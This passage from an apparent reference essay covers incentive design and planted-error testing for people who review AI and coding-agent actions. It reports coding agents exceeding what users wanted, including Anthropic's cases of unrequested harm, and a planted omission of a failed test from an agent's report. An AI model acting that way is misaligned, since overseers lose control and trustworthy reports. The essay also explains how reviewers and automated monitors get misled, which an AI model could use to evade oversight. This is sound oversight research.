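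It doesn't demonstrate this, because it has no expert answers to compare with the agents' answers. It does show that disagreement isn't always a sign of error either. The agents disagreed about the numerical correctness of 40 records, all because of one question of interpretation. Each record had a confidence score whose meaning nobody had specified. One agent marked these records as uncertain, and the other ignored the score and judged the arithmetic. Neither found a miscalculation. Adding one sentence to the instructions might have raised agreement on numerical correctness from 80% to 100% without correcting anything in the data. Bhatnagar and Marla plan to have two qualified people judge every record independently, but at the time of writing they had not yet chosen the reviewers.

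## How quality measures can push reviewers towards approval

When a reviewer's bonus, promotion or standing depends on a measure, the reviewer has a reason to make the decisions that score well, which may not be the ones that stop harmful outputs. With some common ways of counting errors, a reviewer can get the best score by approving cases they believe are probably harmful.

### From a 1% threshold to a 94% threshold

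By the formula in the first section, a reviewer should stop approving when the probability of harm reaches C / (C + L), where C is the loss from a false rejection and L is the loss from a false approval. If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%. The next steps, which add the team's scoring, are this reference's own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose first that the team scores reviewers on accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. Reviewers then get the best expected score by approving any case they think has less than a 50% chance of causing serious harm. A reviewer who sees a 40% chance would therefore raise their expected accuracy by approving the case.

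This assumes that someone discovers every error. In practice, an engineer whose harmless change gets rejected will often complain, while a false approval looks like any other approval until something goes wrong. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, q the probability that the team discovers a false approval, r the probability that it discovers a false rejection, and K the penalty for any discovered error. Approving then has an expected penalty of pqK, and rejecting has one of (1 − p)rK. K cancels out, and the reviewer does best to approve when

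p < r / (q + r)

If q is 2% and r is 30%, the threshold is 0.30/0.32, or about 94%.

| Penalties for a false approval and a false rejection | Share of each that the team discovers | Reviewer's best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 100% and 100% | 1% |
| Equal | 100% and 100% | 50% |
| Equal | 2% and 30% | 94% |
| Equal | 100% and 30% | 23% |
| 99 and 1 | 2% and 30% | 13% |

As the last two rows show, fixing only one of the two problems is not enough. The threshold is still only 23% if the team finds every false approval but keeps equal penalties, and 13% if the penalties match the true losses but the team misses some false approvals.

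At these discovery rates, reviewer B in the 1,000-output example would have about nine discovered errors, nearly all of them false rejections, while the reviewer who approved everything would average 0.4. A manager comparing the two records would probably promote the reviewer who approved everything, even though reviewer B did the better job.

Most reviewers also care about the harm itself, so few would go as far as 94%. But Tomasz, who thought the coding agent's change had a 10% chance of causing harm, would have protected his record by approving it.

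He would also have protected it by writing nothing down. Suppose a note about the risk raises the chance that someone later traces a false approval to him from 2% to 20%. At a 10% probability of harm, his expected penalty rises from 0.2% of K to 2%, so recording a risk carries ten times the expected penalty of accepting it silently. The team can reduce this effect by treating an unrecorded risk as a more serious fault than a recorded one that turned out badly, though reviewers might respond by attaching the same vague warning to every approval.

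### Why larger penalties are a poor remedy

In principle, the team can correct for hidden errors by dividing each loss by the chance of discovering it. The reviewer then loses L/q, or 4,950 points, for a discovered false approval and C/r, or about 3.3 points, for a discovered false rejection. The expected penalty for approving is p × 0.02 × 4,950 = 99p, which brings the threshold back to 1%.

But a penalty of that size is unfair to apply to individuals, because luck largely determines who receives it. A reviewer who makes four false approvals in a month has a 92% chance that none is discovered. If one is discovered, the penalty is as large as that for 1,485 discovered false rejections. A reviewer who makes 20 false approvals in the same month still has a 67% chance of receiving no penalty for them.

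There is also a limit to how much an employer can penalize a reviewer. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on paying people who label data, points out that harsh penalties can motivate effort even when checks are rare, but that most real schemes cannot make pay negative. If the team caps the penalty for a false approval at 100 points and keeps the penalty for a false rejection at 3.3, the reviewer's best threshold rises to 33%. The team could instead shrink both penalties in proportion, but a discovered false rejection would then carry a penalty of only 0.07 points.

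The correction also depends on q, which the team can only estimate. If the true value is 4%, the 4,950-point penalty gives a threshold of 0.5%, and if it is 1%, the threshold is 2%. A reviewer who can guess which harms will surface may check for those carefully and check for the rest less carefully. A reviewer who fears the large penalty may reject or escalate nearly everything.

Discovering more of the false approvals is better. If the team audits a random 10% of approvals and the auditors recognise every bad one, q rises from 2% to about 12%, and the penalty needed falls from 4,950 to about 840. A 30% audit lowers it to about 315. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes the same kind of check for an AI auditor that flags wrong answers during training. A judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones, so the auditor cannot hide errors by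 never flagging anything. The same principle applies to human reviewers, although auditing them costs more.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output, because missing one is direct evidence of poor judgment. The team knows the right answer to every planted case, so it discovers every mistake reviewers make on these cases and can use weights of 99 and 1 without correction.

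It makes more sense to measure errors in live work for the whole team than for each reviewer. If ten reviewers each make four false approvals a month, the team makes 480 in a year and discovers about ten, or one per reviewer. Each reviewer has a 38% chance of having no discovered errors in a year, so the difference between a reviewer with none and one with two is mostly luck. The team's total is still imprecise, but it could reveal a large change. But if a bonus were based on that total, each reviewer would gain only a tenth of the reward for their own care. The total is more useful for deciding whether to change the rules, the staffing or the audit rate.

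### Rewarding the part of the job that is easy to measure

Reviewers also do work that rarely appears in an error count, such as opening an attached folder or explaining a rejection well enough for the engineer to fix the problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Workers have limited attention, so the more they give to one task, the harder it is to attend to the others. Rewarding a measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured ones, even if the employer only wanted people to work harder.

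Their clearest case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is split between speed and detail. With a fixed wage, the owner can ask for a sensible mix. But any bonus for punctuality rewards only the time spent on speed, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. The best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

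The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. Let v₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and v₂ its value on the unmeasured one. Let k describe how strongly the tasks compete, from 0 for no competition to 1 for full competition. If the measure is perfectly accurate, their formula for the best reward reduces to

v₁ − k × v₂

Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 1 when spent on speed and 3 when spent on careful reading, and k is 0.5. The best reward for speed is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the team should, if anything, penalize speed. If careful reading made other work easier, k would be negative and the best reward for speed would rise. That might happen when a reviewer learns a system thoroughly and then handles later cases faster.

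The argument against paying per case applies well to reviewers, because an approval without reading is about as useless as a renovation without attention to detail. The argument is weaker where it assumes that people do some careful work unprompted, since a fixed wage won't get careful reading from a reviewer who would never do any without a reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the job instead of the pay. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A safety team could separate routine cases with clear answers from difficult ones and pay a flat salary for reviewing the difficult ones. It can't split a single case this way, because the same person has to read it and decide. Removing a competing reward also helps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody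 who benefits from an approval should oversee it.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example from academic publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, submissions to the journal Organization Science rose by 42%, while a standard readability score fell. AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of both trends. It increased more at business schools that had shifted their publishing towards a list of prestigious journals after the list appeared in 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues treat that shift as a sign that a school rewards publication counts. The findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, but the evidence is indirect, and readable prose is only a small part of good research.

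Fahn and Li argue that in offices that use AI to draft documents, employers reward visible output while careful checking goes largely unseen. They want firms to promote people for catching subtle errors instead of for volume and speed. But rewarding only catches encourages reviewers to reject work, and if false alarms carry no penalty, reviewers will raise many of them.

### Scoring probabilities instead of verdicts

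A team can also score the probabilities that reviewers state. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of harm and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so lower scores are better.

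Suppose a reviewer believes that a case has a 10% chance of being harmful.

| Probability reported | Score if harmful | Score if harmless | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 |

The honest report has the lowest expected score, which is the best one. If the reviewer believes p and reports f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when f equals p. If the errors weren't squared, a reviewer who believed the risk was 10% would have an expected score of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%, and so would do better to report no risk. A small change in the formula can therefore turn a score that rewards honesty into one that rewards approval.

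The Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities. Reporting 1% instead of 10% worsens this reviewer's score by only 0.008 on average, even though the two reports fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the same understatement worsens the average score by about 0.14. But anyone who reports 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so a team using this rule should set a minimum report, such as 0.1%.

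A proper score also needs reliable outcomes. If harm comes to light in only 2% of harmful approvals and the team records the rest as harmless, a reviewer who believes an approval has a 10% chance of being harmful should expect only a 0.2% chance that harm will be recorded. That reviewer gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.2%, so the score rewards predicting the team's records instead of the risk. The team should score only planted cases and randomly chosen live cases that senior reviewers have adjudicated.

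### Peer prediction

Adjudication is expensive, and some cases have no clear outcome. Peer prediction pays reviewers based on how their reports compare with one another's, so it can be used without knowing the right answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) sets out the method for situations such as product reviews.

An example in the paper's earlier manuscript, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), shows why paying people simply to agree does not work. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%, so 65% are pleased overall. A displeased buyer has reason to suspect that the product is bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased. If her pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, she should claim to be pleased.

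The effect is stronger in a queue where bad cases are rare. In the 1,000-output example, D also rejects only 30% of the outputs that B rejects, so a bonus for agreement gives B a reason to approve outputs that B thinks are unsafe.

Peer prediction avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of someone else's. From past data, the organiser works out that a report of "displeased" implies a 54% chance that the next buyer is pleased, while a report of "pleased" implies 71%, and then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The displeased buyer believes the chance is 54%, so under the logarithmic rule her expected score is better if she reports honestly (−0.69) than if she pretends to be pleased (−0.75). She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it.

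Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves honest reporting the best choice for people who don't mind risk. Miller and colleagues use this to make the reward large enough to outweigh the effort of evaluating a product or a conflict of interest. Larger rewards may not improve judgment much, however. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve raters' overall accuracy, though without AI help they did better on cases that the AI model got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). People who dislike risk may also misreport their judgments to make their pay less variable. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging scores over several colleagues to reduce the effect of luck.

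The method's main weakness is that it rewards honesty only if colleagues are honest too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as one of two conditions the method needs, because truth-telling is one equilibrium among many, and uninformative equilibria can be at least as rewarding. The other condition is that one person's observation must carry some information about the other's.

### The case for spot checks

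Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that people can often easily coordinate on an uninformative answer. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Judging an essay properly takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. If every student grades by formatting, their grades will agree without anyone having read the essays.

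In their model, this signal takes no effort to observe, contains no information about quality and looks the same to every grader. They prove that any scheme that relies only on the graders' reports, and works without prior knowledge of how those reports are distributed, will in some situations make every grader better off using this signal. The scheme cannot detect which signal the graders used. Coding-agent changes also have signals that take little effort to check, such as a passing test suite, a short list of edits or a reassuring note from the agent.

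Gao and colleagues then compare two schemes that use some trusted answers. Both check a random share of reports against a trusted grader and pay for accuracy on those. On the unchecked reports, one uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount. With flat pay, a grader does best to be careful whatever colleagues do, once the share of reports checked reaches

cost of careful grading / extra reward for careful work when checked

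If a reviewer would give up at most 1 point to avoid the effort of careful reading, and careful reading earns 10 more points on a checked case, the team has to check 10% of cases.

The peer-prediction version needs at least as many checks as flat pay to make honesty the best outcome for everyone, because it pays people for coordinating on unchecked cases. The checks have to outweigh that payment as well as the effort of honest reviewing. Under flat pay, coordination earns nothing. The proof requires that everyone would earn more by reporting the low-effort signal than by being honest if there were no checks and reviewing took no effort. Gao and colleagues show that the schemes they examined meet this condition in natural settings.

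The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Miller and colleagues' original method, because its organiser has to know the probabilities in advance, but that method also has uninformative equilibria. Gao and colleagues also describe the experimental results as mixed, with honest reports in some studies and collusion in another. They report that their own flat-pay system worked well over three years of a large class.

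Xu and colleagues, who include Resnick, reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments, though larger rewards would reduce the number of checks needed. They add up pay case by case, whereas a tournament that ranks people can motivate effort for less money. They also assume that careless graders all see the same signal. Xu and colleagues add that the theorem's condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it describes a setting where peer prediction already gives no incentive for effort.

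A simulation of 50 workers labelling 500 items compared peer prediction with spot checks in a different setting. When workers made a moderately high effort, several peer-prediction schemes motivated them as well as spot-checking slightly under 50% of items would, and two schemes based on agreement were equivalent to checking more than 60%. When everyone made little effort, the schemes were much weaker, because each worker's score depended on colleagues' careless answers.

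These figures don't carry over well to a safety queue. The simulated items had four possible answers, each fairly common, so two careless workers seldom agreed. In a queue where 98% of outputs are acceptable, two reviewers who approve everything always agree. The simulation also assumed that workers report honestly, and it included no low-effort signal that they could share. Xu and colleagues accept that this may be a very strong objection in practice, and give the example of people who label AI answers by how authoritative they sound.

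Researchers now apply peer prediction to language models too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and many experts to judge them. A review team of six people is much smaller and usually has a senior colleague who can supply trusted answers, so flat pay with spot checks is the better choice. Comparing reports is still an easy way to decide which cases the senior colleague should read.

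### Seven measures and how to game them

There is little direct evidence on how people who review AI respond to being measured. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as conceptual or based on artificial tasks with proxy measures. The table below therefore shows what the incentives could lead a reviewer to do, not how often reviewers do it.

| Measure | How to score well without judging well | A safer use |
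|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Approve on sight | Planning how many reviewers the team needs |
| Approval rate | Adjust doubtful decisions until the rate meets the target | Comparing thresholds when reviewers get random cases |
| Agreement | Approve whenever colleagues probably will | Choosing cases to discuss |
| Overturn rate | Approve, because few people appeal against an approval | Finding unclear rules |
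| Escalation rate | Keep doubtful cases if the target is low, or pass everything on if it is high | Finding gaps in the policy or in reviewers' knowledge |
| Miss rate on known cases | Reject everything, or learn to spot the planted cases | Feedback to each reviewer, with false rejections beside it |
| Quality of written reasons | Decide first and write a fluent justification afterwards | Settling disagreements |

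Throughput is probably the worst measure to reward, though it is the easiest to collect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of code passing through human review does not measure how deeply people reviewed it, how many defects escaped or whether the review changed any verdict.

Reviewers can lower their overturn rate without improving their judgment by approving borderline cases. The people who asked for approval have no reason to appeal, so wrong approvals are less likely to be noticed than wrong rejections. The rate is more informative if the team reopens approvals and rejections at random and calculates it only from those cases.

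Written reasons are harder to fake, at least when they have to mention something specific. *OSReward* (2026), which tests automated judges of computer-using agents, required people to write down their reasoning with each verdict. According to the paper, this discourages snap judgments and gives senior reviewers something concrete to settle. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by comparing verdicts with and without written reasons. AI also makes it easy to produce a polished explanation of a decision that nobody thought about. A senior reviewer should therefore check whether the reason identifies a relevant fact in the case, such as which folder the agent can now read, and ignore how well it is written.

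The miss rate on known cases is the best starting point for measuring an individual reviewer, provided that the team combines it with the false rejection rate and weights each by the loss that error causes. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are unacceptable, and the loss is 99 for each miss and 1 for each false rejection, the expected loss is 1,980 times the miss rate plus 980 times the false rejection rate. Approving everything gives an expected loss of 1,980, and rejecting everything gives 980. The expected loss is 426 for Reviewer B, 993 for the lax reviewer and 239 for the strict reviewer, who had the lowest accuracy of the three.

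This score still rewards reviewers who learn to recognise planted cases, and it covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. The team has to keep making new cases from recent false approvals and check live approvals for harms missing from the planted set.

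## Experiments that plant errors in front of reviewers

Researchers and AI companies have used planted errors to test people who check AI output. These people usually missed most of the errors, though none belonged to a trained AI safety team.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it takes an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people answer these requests. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

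Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only the tester or only the classifier, and the rest of this table follows from its totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
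| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six.

Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down a person's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes review becoming reflexive as a result. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely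 to reach 50 prompts before the test, and fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

The 13.6% figure probably reflects casual approval more than safety review. The testers were working outside their own projects and would lose nothing if a command deleted the files. They also had a coding task to finish, whereas a review team's main job is to check. Anthropic reports no figure for how many harmless prompts they rejected, so the result doesn't show how many testers missed the danger and how many noticed it but approved anyway. Anthropic also published the figure in an article announcing that the classifier would become the default on several subscription plans, so the company was promoting its own alternative to human approval.

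Even so, 86% of people who knew they were being evaluated approved a clearly dangerous command. A safety team should measure how often its own reviewers do this before assuming that training has fixed the problem.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. The 52 cases included actions that employees had refused, so we can't use them to compare the classifier fairly with human reviewers. Both posts recommend that people continue to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

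Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

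### What an approval rate leaves out

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure leaves out prompts that users have turned off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

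Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single prompts. But someone can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that users are better at finding dangers in plans. A plan is probably also easier to understand than a single command whose purpose depends on the 20 commands before it.

OpenAI has published similar figures for an automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the internet. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent approves or denies the request. On internal traffic, this reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, a higher rate than that of the people using Claude Code. That rate alone is poor evidence of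 carelessness, because the reviewer also denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic cases in which an agent took a risky step on its own initiative, such as weakening security settings or transferring data.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer denies 45 of the 50 and mistakenly denies 45 harmless requests. A careless reviewer denies 90 requests at random.

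| Reviewer | Requests denied | Approval rate | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 99.1% | 5 of 50 |
| Careless | 90 | 99.1% | more than 49 of 50, on average |

A team therefore cannot identify careless review from the approval rate alone. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the team has to look at cases with known answers to find out what caused the change.

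The classifier's 89% and the OpenAI reviewer's 90.3% are not comparable because the two companies ran different tests. Anthropic put dangerous commands into testers' coding sessions, while OpenAI used synthetic cases built around particular threats. Each company decided for itself what counted as dangerous, and OpenAI's test had no human reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people testing the system found ways to mislead it, and that it doesn't see what an agent does inside the sandbox.

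Both systems reduce approval fatigue by asking people fewer questions. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person can read three requests carefully, but the team also needs to check a random sample of the 713 approvals for actions the reviewer should have denied.

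### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Safety reviewers also have to look for something they rarely find. In the 2005 *Nature* paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Researchers now call this the prevalence effect.

The effect can be strong enough to make majority votes harmful. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. The majority verdict of seven students was slightly worse than a single student's.

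The reason is simple arithmetic. If three people each miss a case with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, a majority misses it with probability

3m² − 2m³

If three reviewers work independently and each misses more than half of the errors, but not all of them, a majority vote misses more than a single reviewer does. For example, if each reviewer misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. If any one of the three can stop the case, the team misses only about 22%, though it will also make more false rejections.

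Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. The students knew what share of the images showed cancerous cells, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should say "cancerous" less often when cancer is rare. That habit is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in safety review.

Airport security has long used planted cases to deal with this. Threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught them. This gives screeners practice with objects they might otherwise not see for months. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people search more cautiously for rare targets, and most of them failed. A series of short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept finding rare targets afterward even without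 feedback. The participants weren't working screeners, but a 2013 study by Wolfe and others found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners too. Establishing whether planted images help screeners find more real weapons is much harder, because nobody can count the weapons that get through.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea in a working queue. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, 290 participants sorted the same kind of blood cell images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback only on those. In every group, 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. The share among the known-answer images was also 20% in some groups, but 50% in others.

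When cancerous cells made up 20% of both the known-answer cases and the rest of the queue, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. When the share rose to 50% in the known-answer cases alone, participants missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. Known-answer cases therefore change people's decisions as well as measuring them.

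Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They first corrected each person's probabilities using that person's answers on the known-answer images. Then they averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image and corrected the average in the same way. If p is the probability before a correction and f is the probability after it, the formula is

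ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The known-answer images determine α and β for each correction. If people systematically underestimate the probability of the rare answer, a positive β raises their estimates. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.5, an average estimate of 20% becomes about 53%.

In the groups where both shares were 20%, the two corrections together gave a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. With nine yes-or-no answers per image, the miss rate was 28%. The second correction was essential. The first alone raised individual miss rates to about 60%, perhaps because each person had judged too few known-answer images for a stable correction. Averaging nine people's estimates after the first correction still left a miss rate of about 55%.

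The general pattern probably applies to AI review, but the effects may differ in size. Bad cases usually make up far less than 20% of a safety queue, and few teams can collect nine judgments per case. The experiment covered only one kind of image, and two of its authors are affiliated with Centaur Labs, which runs DiagnosUs.

### People checking AI work

Reviewers of AI output face a further difficulty, automation bias, when they see the AI's answer before they decide.

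*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which predates current AI systems. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying its figures directly to practice because the AI product was simulated and its 30% error rate was high.

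*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to approving AI output. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the messages caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. They did about equally badly on false statements and on omissions, such as a missing warning. The paper's AI judges had particular trouble with omissions, although it cautions that the tasks were too different for a firm comparison with the physicians. A safety team should plant omissions as well as false statements, for instance by leaving a failed test out of an agent's report.

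*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a larger trial at Yale, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants completed professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or without AI, and experts graded the results out of 7. The trial planted no errors, and nobody had to approve or reject anything. On analytical and writing tasks, people working with AI averaged about 4.35 no matter how capable their model was. The best models working alone scored above 6.

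Merali concludes that participants made the strongest models' answers worse. If so, people may fail to recognise work that is better than their own, and adding a human check could reduce quality. But the participants wrote their own prompts in a chatbot, and the AI-only answers came from a separate exercise, so many participants may never have seen an answer that would have scored 6. The trial shows that a better model doesn't automatically lead to better work from the person using it. It didn't test whether that person would notice a dangerous error.

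Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which doctors' notes from consultations that followed a chatbot interview were almost impossible to tell apart from notes on consultations without one. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed. This is a useful check on the laboratory results, but it doesn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

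Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own experiments, in which systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, but the finding suggests that a test on a reviewer's first day may overstate how well they'll do after months of reviewing mostly correct output.

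### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One possible remedy is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order directly. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a customised GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

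Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who decided first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, which was significant.

This is weak evidence against having safety reviewers decide first, because their value lies in the few cases where the AI is wrong. The trial planted no errors, and the AI alone scored as well as or better than the clinicians, so following it was usually a good strategy.

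The trial also found that the AI's answers were less independent when it saw the clinician's first. Clinicians who decided first had to give the AI their answers before it produced its own list. In a sample of cases, that list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A team that wants an independent second opinion from an AI should therefore hide the reviewer's verdict from the AI too.

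Deciding first doesn't stop people from being influenced afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images before they saw an AI's. The paper measures how far they moved:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

On average, experts moved 0.51 of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, so an expert who said 20% and then saw 40% from the AI would typically settle on about 30%. They moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but dangerous if the AI has made a serious mistake. Even then, if reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer, the team has a record of their own judgment.

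*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI also weakens the skills that oversight depends on. According to the Polish science news site Kopalnia Wiedzy, the paper proposes that people state the reasons or assumptions behind an approval before they click, though not for every trivial action. This should slow reflexive approval, and it would give a calibration review stated reasons to compare. Reviewers could also stay in practice by deciding some cases without AI help.

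### How to run planted cases fairly

A planted case has to look like a live one. If it comes from one of the team's own false approvals, the organiser should change the details so that nobody recognises it. Senior reviewers should judge each case before the team uses it, without knowing the intended answer. If they disagree, or if the reviewer's screen doesn't show enough to reveal the harm, the case is unfair and the team should drop it. Someone outside the project can then try to pick out the planted cases from a set that also contains live ones. If they do no better than guessing, the planted cases are realistic enough.

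Some planted cases should look alarming but be acceptable, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting anything unusual. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a test that covers both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Eighty volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 actions by an AI agent, some unsafe and some legitimate, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists earlier events by time and the other links them to their combined consequences. Comparing these two can show whether a poorly organised screen causes misses, which helps teams avoid wrongly blaming reviewers.

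The team also has to decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer might reject a planted case because of a badly written comment without noticing that the agent was copying customer data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of 36 errors planted in an AI-generated research paper. Participants describe the errors they find in their own words, so the researchers need a rubric to match those descriptions to the planted errors. A safety team can record whether the reviewer stopped the case and whether their reason identified the harm.

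Choosing how often to plant errors involves a compromise. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 live cases a day, one of which is unacceptable, and misses 20% of unacceptable cases. Estimating that miss rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 61 unacceptable planted cases.

| Planted cases per day | Working days to reach 61 | Share of the queue that is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1.0% |
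| 4 | about 15 | 2.5% |

Planting four cases a day gives a quick answer, but it makes the share of bad cases in the queue five times as large, which will probably lower the miss rate that the test is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues recommend one set of cases for measurement, with bad cases about as rare as in live work, and a separate set for practice and feedback, with as many bad cases as the team finds useful. Pooling results across reviewers makes the measurement set more practical. Ten reviewers with one planted case each per day would reach 61 cases in just over six days, though this would only give a miss rate for the team as a whole.

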